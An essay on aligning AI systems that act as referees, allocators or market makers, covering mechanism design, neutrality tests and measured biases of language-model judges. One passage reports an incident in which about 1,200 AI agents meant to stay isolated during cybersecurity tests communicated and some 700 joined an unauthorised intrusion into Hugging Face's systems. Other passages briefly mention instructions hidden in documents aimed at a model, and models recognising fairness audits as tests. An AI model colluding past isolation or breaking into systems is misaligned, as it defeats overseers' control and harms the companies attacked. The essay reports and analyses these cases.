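# Aligning AI that acts as a referee, allocator or market maker

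## Referees, allocators and market makers

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, mostly concerns systems that work for one user or company. But some automated systems rule on disputes, allocate scarce goods or quote prices among people who want incompatible things, as when a baseball call helps the pitcher and hurts the batter. Such a system holds an institutional role, meaning that its decisions bind many parties or set prices for them, under rules meant to apply to all of them. A party is anyone whose outcome the system decides. The operator is whoever runs the system and could change or override it.

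Parties change their behavior in response to the systems that make decisions about them. A team manager quoted in the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) said that batters grew choosier about which pitches to swing at and pitchers threw more aggressively after Major League Baseball let a computer review its umpires' calls in 2026. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) similarly describes markets as feedback systems in which the rules shape what trading agents do and the agents' trades change what everyone else sees. Any account of what these systems should do has to include how people will behave once they know how the systems work.

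### The three roles

A referee decides who is right or what happened. In baseball, a pitch that the batter lets go by is a strike if it passed through an imaginary zone over home plate and a ball if it missed. A human umpire makes the first call. The pitcher, catcher or batter can then challenge it, and the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) decides. According to MLB's announcement (2025), the system uses the track of the pitch from twelve cameras and the batter's certified height. The zone is a flat rectangle 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%, so for a six-foot batter it runs from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. If any part of the ball touches the rectangle, the output is "strike", which replaces the umpire's call.

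Tennis has the opposite order of authority, at least in its rules, but a human override is of little use if the human won't use it. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calling in 2025. The rulebook passage in the BBC's *'Human error'* gives the call to the chair umpire when the system fails to make one, and if the umpire cannot tell, the players replay the point. That summer somebody mistakenly switched off the system on part of Centre Court for a whole game. A shot by Sonay Kartal landed long, no call came, and the umpire ordered a replay of the point, which Kartal won. Her opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, said the umpire told her afterwards that he had seen the ball out.

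An allocator decides who gets a scarce good. Cities use allocators to assign children to schools, and some countries use them to match living kidney donors with patients. *The Match*, a family guide from New York City Public Schools, lists the inputs to the city's allocator as the programs the family ranked, the seats at each program, the child's priority group, and a random number or, at selective programs, a rank based on grades or an audition. The output is an offer. England has unusually clear rules on who can override an allocator. Under the government's *Advice for clerks and appeal panels on school admission appeals*, a family whose child a school has turned away can appeal to an independent panel, which excludes anyone who took part in the original decision. The panel must find for the family if the school misapplied its rules and the child would otherwise have had a place. If the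 school applied every rule correctly, the panel can still find for the family if the family's reasons outweigh the harm of admitting one more pupil.

A market maker stands ready to both buy and sell, and so sets the price each trader faces. An airport currency booth, with its buying and selling prices on a board, is one example. The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, adds in its page *Market Maker* that the firm does this continuously and at publicly quoted prices. A market maker takes in orders and market news and produces two prices, along with a trade for anyone who accepts one of them. Unlike with a referee or an allocator, nobody has to accept. Some market makers are now just formulas running on a blockchain.

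A trade can be cancelled even after it is completed. FINRA oversees American brokers, and under its rule *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, an officer can declare a trade void. The losing side can appeal in some cases. Exchanges cancel trades too. On June 3, 2024, a data glitch showed Berkshire Hathaway shares at $185, when they had last closed above $620,000. Fortune (2024) reported that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled every trade at or below $603,718.30.

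### One painting, two people

Each of these systems has a rule that turns what the parties report or do into an outcome. Economists call this rule a mechanism. A report is whatever a party submits, true or false. Suppose Ana and Ben want the same painting. It is worth $100 to Ana and $60 to Ben, and neither knows how much the other values it. Each sends a sealed bid to an auctioneer, and the higher bid wins.

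If the winner pays her own bid, Ana should not bid $100, because she would gain nothing by winning. She should bid lower, by an amount that depends on what she guesses about Ben. If she guesses badly and bids $55, the painting goes to the person who values it less. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, Ana bids $100 and pays $60. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. Bidding under $100 could only lose her a painting she might have bought for less than it is worth to her, and bidding over $100 could only add cases in which she wins and overpays. Since this holds whatever Ben does, the second-price rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no party can ever do better with a false report than with a true one. New York's guide promises families the same thing when it advises them to list schools in their true order of preference because "there is no better strategy".

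The promise covers Ana and Ben but not the auctioneer, who has seen both bids and can tell Ana that Ben bid $99 even if he bid less. Akbarpour and Li (2020) use nearly this case in *Credible Auctions*. A bidder who offers $100, wins and has to pay $99 can't tell whether the auctioneer inflated the price or someone else really bid $99.

Theorists have long assumed this problem away. When John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory in the 1940s, they imagined "an umpire who supervises the course of play" and tells each player only what the rules require. The economist Roger Myerson put a similar figure at the centre of mechanism design, the study of how to write such rules. His Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007), describes a "trustworthy central mediator" to whom everyone reports separately and in confidence. According to what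 economists call the revelation principle, such a mediator could achieve any outcome that an institution reaches when people act strategically, and could do so with a rule that makes honesty each person's best choice. This is possible because the mediator can work out the lie each person would have told the institution and apply it on that person's behalf.

Even an honest mediator can use a rule that sounds fair but rewards lying. Suppose, using the numbers from Myerson's example, that Ben owns the painting and Ana wants to buy it. The painting is worth either $0 or $80 to Ben and either $100 or $20 to Ana, with even odds in both cases, and each knows only their own value. The mediator asks for both values and, whenever Ana's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between them. Say Ana's true value is $100. If she reports it, half the time Ben reports $80 and she buys at $90, and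 half the time he reports $0 and she buys at $50, so her average gain is $30. If she claims $20 instead, she loses the sale when Ben reports $80 but buys at $10 when he reports $0, so her average gain rises to $45.

Myerson fixes this by making the lie less profitable. When only one of them reports being eager to trade (Ana at $100, or Ben at $0), the sale goes through with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager side a gain of $20. Ana's average gain is then $33.33 whether she lies or not, so she has no reason to lie. The drawback is that a worthwhile sale falls through one time in twelve. The guarantee is also weaker than strategy-proofness, since it holds only while Ana expects Ben to be honest and does not know what he reported. If the mediator revealed that Ben had reported $0, Ana would gain $66.67 on average by lying and $50 by telling the truth.

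### Three kinds of system

The word "AI" covers very different machines in these roles, and a finding about one kind may not carry over to another.

The simplest is a fixed, published algorithm, such as the second-price rule or the ABS rectangle. Anyone who has the inputs can recompute the answer. The algorithm cannot drift by itself, though people can rewrite it. Newsday (2026) reports that the league tried a 19-inch zone in the minor leagues in 2022, then narrowed it to 17 inches, and later raised the top edge after pitchers complained. Nobody can argue with the algorithm, because it has no input for arguments. But a party who can inspect the rule may still have to trust the camera's measurement, which several players at Wimbledon said they did not. Kidney exchanges use a standard optimising algorithm, but the weights it puts on patients are "often opaque", according to *Adapting a Kidney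 Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020).

A learned policy is a rule that a computer has extracted from data rather than one a person wrote. An example is a lender's model that scores applicants by how past borrowers behaved. An inspector can have access to every number inside the model and still be unable to say what would change a given decision, so most inspections test the model on sample cases and examine the results. The policy can drift in two ways. The operator may retrain the model on newer data, which changes the result for the same application. Or the model may stay the same while applicants learn what it rewards and adapt, until their applications no longer resemble the training data.

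Language models are also learned policies. They are just as opaque, and they drift whenever a supplier replaces one version with the next. Unlike other learned policies, they let parties argue their case in ordinary text. This is much of the reason to use them in arbitration and appeals, where someone may need to explain a circumstance that the form didn't cover. It also gives every party new ways to influence the decision. A claim may win because it is better written, even if another is better founded, and a document can contain instructions aimed at the model. Many real systems will be hybrids, in which a language model reads the claim and a fixed formula computes the award, so any mistake the model makes in reading the claim will carry over into the formula.

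### The four requirements

Neutrality means that the outcome depends only on features the rules make relevant, not on who the parties are. Results are a poor guide to neutrality. In the first ABS season, players made 10,557 challenges and won 54% of them, by the Associated Press count. Cincinnati came out 16.8 runs ahead on its challenges and Cleveland 13.4 runs behind. Catchers won 59% of theirs and pitchers 40%. The published zone was the same for every club, but players differed in how well they knew when to challenge. The zone changes with a batter's height, as the rules require, but not with his identity. Lotteries are an even clearer example. New York City Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions* explains that a random number sorts applicants in the same priority group when seats run short, so two children with identical claims can end up with different results under a neutral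 rule.

Predictability means that the parties can tell beforehand how the system will decide a given case. It is different from accuracy, and a system can have either without the other. The ABS, for example, can be predictable even when it departs from the rule book, which describes a three-dimensional zone and counts a pitch that crosses any part of it as a strike. According to Newsday, the ABS checks only a flat slice of that zone at the middle of the plate. A curveball that clips the bottom of the zone at the front edge of the plate and drops out before the midpoint is therefore a strike under the rule book, but the ABS will always call it a ball. Players can learn that and plan around it.

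Commitment means that the system and its operator will follow the announced rule even when departing from it looks better at the time. Predictability means that the parties can foresee what the system will do, and a system can have either property without the other. An auctioneer who promises to charge the second-highest bid but always charges just under the winner's bid is predictable to a regular customer, yet breaks the rule at every sale. A city that runs a school lottery exactly as announced keeps its commitment, though no family can foresee its number. One way to strengthen commitment is to remove the means of departing from the rule. After the mistake on Centre Court, the club removed its operators' ability to switch off the ball tracking manually, according to KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech*.

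Manipulation resistance means that parties gain little from false reports, tampered evidence or trades made to mislead the system. General security overlaps with this. It also covers intruders who want nothing from the mechanism, but it can miss a party who lies through the proper channel. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, whom Akbarpour and Li quote, defined cheating in 1972 as behaviour that misrepresentation can make look "legal". When Ana tells the mediator that the painting is worth $20 to her, she breaks into nothing, so no password or encryption would stop her. A better rule or a way of checking her claim might. In baseball, for example, a batter who could state his own height would have a reason to understate it, since a shorter player gets a smaller strike zone. Independent testers therefore measure every player without shoes, and do so between ten in the morning and noon because people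 shrink slightly during the day.

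## Alignment to many parties instead of one user

Most alignment work starts by judging an AI assistant on whether it does what its user wants, such as drafting the letter they had in mind, and then adds limits to protect everyone else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should help people live well, not only keep them from harm, but it also leaves users and communities to decide what the system should aim for.

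No single person's wishes can settle what a referee should aim for. If Ana and Ben disagree about who should keep a rental deposit, any money Ana gets is money Ben loses. They also prepare for the referee they expect, so if they know it gives weight to photographs, they will take photographs, perhaps from angles that help their case.

People judge an assistant by how well it serves whoever instructs it. The argument for judging an AI referee, allocator or market maker by a separate standard is that the parties it serves want incompatible outcomes and act on how they expect it to decide. A system that picks the outcome that looks best in each case therefore changes the cases it gets later, and it can end up with worse outcomes than a system that follows a rule even when another outcome looks better.

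### Needs of 8 and 5

Suppose Ana and Ben both need the same item, and an allocator asks each to rate their need from 0 to 10. Ana's true need is 8 and Ben's is 5. The allocator gives the item to whoever reports the higher need and tosses a coin if they tie. If both are honest, Ana gets the item and the need served is 8.

Ben gets nothing by being honest, but he could get the item by claiming 9. Ana can respond by claiming 10, and Ben then has a chance only if he also claims 10. Because the claims are identical, the allocator tosses its coin. Ana's need of 8 and Ben's need of 5 are each met with probability 1/2, so the expected need served is 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. Neither can gain by going back to their true need, because anyone who claims less than 10 against a claim of 10 gets nothing.

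No single decision here looks wrong, since the item always goes to someone with the highest claim. An operator who scored the allocator by the claims it satisfied would see the score rise from 8 to 10, while the real need served fell from 8 to 6.5. Tossing a coin without collecting claims would have served just as much real need. Training the allocator on more cases like this one would not help, because it is impossible to tell from two claims of 10 who needs the item more.

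If Ana and Ben had equal means, and what they were willing to pay reflected their needs, the second-price rule from the painting example would fix the problem. Ana would bid 8, win and pay 5. Cities do not sell school seats this way, but some assign them by strategy-proof rules that get honest rankings without payment. Those rules work because children want different schools. When everybody wants the same item, their rankings don't show who needs it most.

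### Objections

Telling the allocator to maximise total welfare would not fix the problem, because a welfare maximiser that believed the claims would also give the item to the person who claimed the greater need. To do better, it has to choose a rule with people's reactions in mind, and then keep to that rule even when breaking it would raise welfare. Myerson's mediator kept Ana honest by letting some worthwhile sales fall through. Suppose Ana instead expects the mediator to relent and complete every worthwhile sale at the same prices. If she truthfully reports $100, she gains $20 when Ben reports $80 and $50 when he reports $0, or $35 on average. If she claims $20, she gains nothing when Ben reports $80 and $80 when he reports $0, or $40 on average. Completing every worthwhile sale therefore gives her a reason to lie.

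Adding up welfare also requires a common scale. In the example, Ana's 8 and Ben's 5 are on the same scale by assumption. In real disputes, people often disagree about the scale, so whoever sets it decides part of the dispute.

Treating the operator as the system's single principal, whether that is a league running the strike zone or a city running school admissions, is only partly right. Somebody has to write the rule, repair it when it works badly and answer for it. But Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an AI perfectly aligned to the organisation that runs it can still produce bad outcomes if the organisation's goals conflict with other people's. Some operators can profit by cheating, like an auctioneer who invents a rival bid. Others may still want one party to win on a particular day. Baseball suggests a limit on the operator's control. The league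 can redraw the strike zone between seasons, as it did in the minor leagues, but a computer that widened the zone late in a close game at the league's request would be useless as a referee.

The system could instead combine the parties' preferences, for example by voting. Social choice theory studies how to do this. With only Ana and Ben, a vote ends in a tie. With more people, a majority can vote to take the item from whoever needs it most. People can also still lie about their preferences. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that any voting rule with no randomness and at least three possible winners either lets one voter always decide the result or sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot. A newer method, generative social choice, tries to generalise from people's known preferences, which could let an AI regulator act quickly by guessing what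 the population would approve. Edelman and colleagues object that such AI representatives are not accountable to the people they speak for, and that the method assumes people's preferences don't change.

Aggregation is more promising for choosing a rule than for deciding a case under it. Edelman and colleagues describe an experiment by Klingefjord and colleagues in which a language model interviewed people about what matters in a hard choice, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants then judged which of two values would make someone wiser in that situation, and an algorithm used those judgments to find the values the group thought wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging for anyone who wants the public to help write an allocator's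 rules, but it is weak evidence about how people would react to being denied a kidney or a school place, since the participants were deciding how a chatbot should talk.

The strongest objection today is that a capable enough AI could detect false claims. Better models can compare a claim with bank records, medical notes or the party's earlier statements, which helps. Suppose Ana is honest, Ben claims 10, and the AI catches nine in ten false claims and never accuses an honest person. When it catches Ben, it corrects his claim to 5 and gives Ana the item. The expected need served is now 7.7, much better than with a coin toss. But Ben still gains by lying, because honesty gets him nothing and a lie gives him a one-in-ten chance of an item he values at 5, with no penalty if the AI catches him.

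If the allocator now announces a penalty for anyone caught lying, worth one point to Ben, he gains 0.5 points on average from the lie but loses 0.9, so he does better by telling the truth. The detector is no better than before. Ben's behaviour changes because there is a rule about what follows a false claim and he believes the allocator will apply it. An AI that forgave him because the penalty could no longer change what he had claimed would soon face more false claims. A penalty also makes the detector's mistakes more serious, because the AI would penalise any honest people it wrongly accused.

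Some reports also cannot be checked. An AI can verify a family's address, but no record shows whether the family would prefer the music school to the science school. Where measurement is possible, it is usually better than asking, as with the batters' heights. But even if an AI measures the facts perfectly, people can still change them. If an allocator gives housing to the families in the worst conditions, a family may put off moving out of a damp flat.

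### The developers' published rules

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need judgment for situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version groups its guidance under five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

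So the model has duties to people who are not instructing it. OpenAI also sets firmer limits. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the "red-line principles" unchanged. In the 2025 version, these include a promise not to allow the use of OpenAI's models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". That promise would presumably forbid using a model as an allocator that shuts out an ethnic group on its operator's orders.

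None of this helps a referee decide which of two people should win when either result will hurt one of them. Professional norms might help more than the rest, because human judges and arbitrators have norms of impartiality that a model in their position could follow. It is harder to say which profession's norms a model should follow when it quotes prices.

Even-handedness in these documents mostly means neutrality between opinions rather than between parties to a dispute. In its 2025 overview, OpenAI gives the neutral political stance as an example of something that needs a default, and says such defaults make the model more predictable while leaving developers free to change them. A model could give a balanced account of rent control and still side with the landlord in a deposit dispute because the landlord writes more persuasively. Neutrality that the developer can turn off also gives the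 tenant little protection if the developer is the landlord's company.

The Spec's chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them, shows the difficulty more clearly. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Quoted text and documents have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the model follows the later one. Mowshowitz judges this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the Spec now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant", but the model still takes orders.

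Suppose an arbitration company uses such a model to settle the deposit dispute. If Ana and Ben both submit their arguments as user messages, Ana may write "consider only the lease" and Ben, writing after her, "consider our text messages too". Taken literally, the ordering favours Ben because he wrote second. The company can avoid this by passing both submissions to the model as quoted text. The model should then treat them as evidence and not as instructions, which also guards against commands hidden in a document.

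But the company now holds all the authority, and its later instructions replace its earlier ones. If it promised Ana and Ben a decision based on the lease alone, then read the text messages and changed its mind, the model would have an instruction to follow and no obvious reason to refuse, unless the change broke the law or another of OpenAI's fixed rules. The chain of command determines whom the model should obey, but it doesn't make the company keep its promise.

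In a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns that a model undermines people's agency if it decides for them what they truly want or which future they should choose. This is a reason for an allocator not to maximise welfare on its own initiative. Mowshowitz also lists "third-party manipulation" as one of three sources of risk in the new version. In a dispute, though, the parties themselves have the strongest motive to manipulate the model, and it still has to listen to them.

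Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's "rules of action" with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and thinks the October update widened the gap. Good character may well help when an operator asks for something dishonest that no rule anticipated, but it helps Ana and Ben less when they want to know beforehand how a case like theirs will be decided. Two honest and considerate arbitrators can disagree about the same lease, and a considerate one may be more easily swayed by a sad letter. Anyone who gives Claude or GPT this job still has to tell it which facts count, how to weigh them, and who may change the rule once a case has begun.

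### Institutions for AI, and AI as the institution

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 treat alignment as a problem about institutions. They mostly cover AI systems that are subject to rules, with only a few pages on systems that apply rules to people.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies institutional design within a single AI system. Developers now train models largely by rating their outputs, which Chai compares to keeping order in a city with police but no property rights. Chai proposes instead dividing the system into five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, that compete for computing resources. The designer sets the modules' boundaries and the terms of competition so that each does best by behaving well. Chai does not expect this to end misbehaviour, only to make it disadvantageous, detectable and correctable. The paper also argues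 that averaging people's conflicting ratings treats a political problem as a technical one, which applies directly to referees. But unlike the modules, people such as Ana and Ben are owed a fair hearing, and a designer can't redraw them.

In *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment*, the AI systems are traders and the institution is the exchange they trade on. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, favouring the best price and then the earliest arrival. This rewards speed, because a fast trader can act on news before a slower one withdraws an outdated offer. An exchange can instead collect the orders that arrive in a short interval and treat them as simultaneous, which shifts the competition from speed to price. This changes the traders' behaviour without requiring them to be more virtuous. According to the paper, however, batching may make price changes less continuous.

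The same paper separates what one can prove about a rule from what depends on the people or programs using it. A programmer can verify that an exchange respects its order of priority and completes every possible trade, but whether traders race, stall or withdraw depends on the traders. The distinction also applies to the allocator with needs of 8 and 5. One could prove that it always gives its item to the highest claim, and the proof would still hold after both claims had become worthless. The paper is a position paper and does not test its proposals on AI traders.

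*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with an incident from July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the tests. Törnberg concludes that aligning each model separately will not be enough, and proposes seven principles for the rules that should govern groups of agents. For instance, in a journal for AI researchers, an operator would earn credits when its agents review papers and spend them when its agents submit one.

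One of those principles also applies when the AI is itself the institution. An AI that edits a journal decides whose findings enter the scientific record, and the researchers who submit to it are parties in the full sense. Törnberg would let an AI editor keep its authority only while it performs well, record the reasons for its decisions and allow independent appeals. He warns that scoring editors on performance may push them towards safe, conventional choices, and that an appeal to a reviewer with the same biases will repeat the original mistake. He presents the principles as hypotheses and proposes to test them by running matched groups of agents under different rules.

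Edelman and colleagues come closest to joining the two subjects, since they want to align AI systems and the institutions around them together. They list school choice and kidney exchange among designs that rest on bare preferences, and object that a preference does not record why someone holds it. A family may rank a school first because a grandparent lives next door or because it impresses the neighbours, and the allocator receives the same list either way. They also criticise written principles, including OpenAI's Spec, because a phrase like "be helpful" has no fixed structure, so a model may interpret it differently in each new situation. They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that include people's reasons and the norms they share.

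An allocator given people's reasons could make finer distinctions than one given only their rankings, but people would also have more opportunities to lie. Once Ben learns that a sick grandparent counts for more than prestige, he has a motive to invent one, and a language model can help him do it convincingly. Edelman and colleagues list how to stop AI negotiators from falsely claiming principled commitments as an open question, and they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

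## Neutrality between parties

Suppose an AI referee reads the files in the deposit dispute between Ana and Ben and awards the money to Ana. We can check whether her name affected the decision by swapping the two names throughout the files and having the referee decide again. A neutral referee would now award the money to Ben, because his name is on the stronger file. Economists say a referee satisfies anonymity if swapping the parties' names also swaps their outcomes.

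Suppose Ana submits file x, Ben submits file y, and Ana wins with probability p(x, y). Anonymity requires that p(y, x) = 1 − p(x, y) for every pair of files. If the two files are identical, p must be 1/2, so a referee that has to name a winner must choose at random, much as New York's school lottery does.

Neutrality requires more than ignoring the parties' names. If a referee awards every deposit to whoever writes the most words, swapping the names won't change its decisions, but it is still deciding on something the rules don't make relevant. A party's role can be relevant. If the rules require the landlord to prove any damage, the tenant wins when the evidence is evenly balanced, so a fair test should swap the parties' names but keep their roles the same.

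In voting theory, "neutrality" has the narrower meaning that a rule treats the options alike, while "anonymity" means that it treats the voters alike. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that has both properties and also responds to votes in the right direction, meaning that an option that is tied or ahead must win if one voter moves towards it. Under anonymity, only the vote totals count. Under neutrality, the result switches if every voter switches sides. Equal totals must therefore give a tie, because switching every vote leaves them unchanged. Since one voter moving towards a tied option makes it win, a lead of one vote is always enough.

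A chairman's casting vote breaks anonymity because it gives one voter extra weight, and requiring two thirds to amend a constitution breaks neutrality between options because it favours the existing text. May's conditions leave only majority rule because a vote records nothing except which side the voter takes. A deposit dispute involves a lease, photographs and messages, and many rules for weighing them are neutral, so the operator can't choose a rule on neutrality alone.

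### Equal treatment and equal results

Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 600, and 60 of 100 applicants from the north of a city pass but only 40 of 100 from the south. The rule treats applicants equally, since nobody's result would change if they gave a different address. To approve 50 from each area, the lender would have to set the cutoff above 600 in the north and below 600 in the south. An applicant who scored exactly 600 would then be approved in the south but refused in the north.

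When two groups differ in something the rule counts, the lender has to choose between equal treatment and equal results. As with the baseball challenges, a gap in results doesn't prove bias, but it is a good reason to check whether the score includes something irrelevant, such as the applicant's postcode.

### Credible neutrality

A neutral referee is of little use if the parties cannot tell that it is neutral. Buterin (2020), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular. Paying two coins to anyone who adds a block of transactions to the Ethereum chain is credibly neutral, but paying Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of good code is not, even if he deserves them. People also need to see that everyone else can see the neutrality, because they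 don't want to join a system that others may abandon the next day.

Buterin gives four design rules: write no specific people or outcomes into the mechanism, publish it and let anyone verify that it ran correctly, keep it simple, and don't change it often. Simplicity matters because a designer with fifty interacting settings can probably find a combination that favours a friend, which is much harder with one or two. Frequent changes are a problem because a designer who can revise the rule next month will know by then who stands to gain.

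A language model can follow some of these rules. An operator can easily keep names out of the model's instructions, but cannot inspect what the model learned in training about names, dialects or employers. Buterin also wants most of the information in a decision to come from the participants, but a language model brings a great deal of its own.

Open execution is possible if the operator uses a model that anyone can download and publishes the instructions and settings. Ben could then rerun his own case, though he might not get the same answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five language models from 2026 by sending them the same comparisons twice. On a set of ordinary user questions, the models repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts. Typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of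 writing text, were more consistent, and six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts.

No language model is simple in Buterin's sense, but an operator can get closer with a hybrid system, in which the model only extracts the facts and a short published rule determines the decision. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tried this with nine models in *When Names Change Verdicts*. Irrelevant details changed the decision less often in seven of them, and the median reduction across all nine was 49%. With GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted the facts inconsistently.

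An operator can also leave a downloaded model unchanged for years. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier decides when it changes, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) warns that suppliers sometimes update models without notice. A better model can have a new bias. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) compared the weaknesses that OpenAI's models pointed out in research papers. Few of GPT-5's criticisms concerned the appendix, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol relied on it much more heavily for every conference in the sample.

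A frozen, downloadable model with published instructions can largely satisfy three of the rules, but not the one requiring simplicity. The parties cannot tell from such a model's design whether it is neutral, so they need evidence from tests.

### The swap test

The usual test is to submit the same case twice with one irrelevant detail swapped and see whether the decision changes. Suppose an operator has 200 past disputes between an Ana and a Ben. It runs each dispute once as written and once with the names swapped. It also runs the original a second time, because language models sometimes answer the same input differently.

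Suppose an AI decides 200 disputes twice, with the parties' names exchanged the second time, and a different file wins in 18 of them. If repeating the disputes without exchanging the names changes the winning file in 6, the names account for about 12 changes in 200, or 6%. The operator should also check which name benefits. If the party called Ana won both times in 15 of the 18 disputes, and the party called Ben did in the other 3, "Ana" won 212 of the 400 decisions and "Ben" won 188. Had the 18 split evenly, each name would have won 200 times, and the totals would have looked fair even though the names were still affecting decisions.

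The operator then repeats the test with Ben's file placed before Ana's, and again with the writing styles exchanged. Style is the hardest to exchange, because one person has to rewrite each statement in the other party's style and another has to check that the facts are unchanged. Deleting the names is no substitute for exchanging the styles. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites experiments in which models made racist decisions from dialect alone, and others in which the prose of a CV revealed who the applicant was after the name had been removed.

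A test for bias between parties should never show the model both versions of a file together. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five recent models to rank four copies of the same job, loan or emergency-room file that differed only in the name. The models ranked the copies equally every time, and did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The ties therefore don't show how the models treat real applicants, who never have identical files. To get a usable measurement, Vohra and Ravikiran had to spread the names across files of different quality.

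### Biases of language-model judges

Researchers have run many bias tests on language models that judge other models' answers, and somewhat fewer on models that make decisions about people. Hardly any of these tests involve two people in dispute, so the results are more useful for choosing which biases to test for in an AI arbitrator than for estimating how often it would err.

Position bias, the preference for an answer because of where it appears, has shrunk the most. Lukassen and colleagues gave each judge 439 pairs of answers, swapped the order, and counted how many more verdicts changed than when the same order was repeated. The excess was 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o, both older models, and at most 6 in 100 for the five 2026 models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But all eight typed decision models showed position bias, the worst of them in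 24 of 100 cases. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, so an operator who chooses them to save money could easily reintroduce the bias.

The bias also varies with the model and the task. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models in March and April 2026 and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Qwen gave almost exactly the same verdicts when asked again, which shows that a judge can be very consistent and still favour one side. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in this study. Yet *BayesJudge* (2026), which had it compare summaries, found 908 cases in which the order affected its answer. It consistently picked the second summary in 794 of those cases and the first in only one.

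The standard remedy for order bias is to run each case in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts differ. This removes any advantage from order, but it can leave many cases undecided. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that four older families of downloadable models reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order changed. An arbitration service with that many ties would need a lot of human arbitrators. Scoring each claim separately doesn't avoid position bias, since *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that models prefer scores at certain positions in the list of possible scores.

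The evidence on length is mixed. Older judges favored padding, meaning extra sentences that add nothing, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. All five 2026 models now mark it down, sometimes enough to reject the better answer. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 models. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that among eight answers to a doctor's question, one twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. The longer answers may have been more complete, which was one of the criteria. A tenant who repeats herself may now do worse than one who writes briefly. If the rules make only the facts relevant, this is no more neutral than the old bias.

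There is much less sign of progress on models' preference for their own writing. Ansari and colleagues had eight 2026 models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank the other seven gave it. Every model favoured itself, by 1.22 places on average, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The preference extended to the other model from the same company, with an average of 1.27 places for the two together. Revealing the names slightly reduced the preference, so hiding them does not remove it. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher, so an audit of marks alone would have missed the bias.

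Other studies mostly agree. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used human verdicts and six unrelated models as a baseline. It found that GPT-5 favoured answers from GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 points and that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points. *CAREBench* (2026), in which leading models graded answers for child safety, found no strong pattern of this kind.

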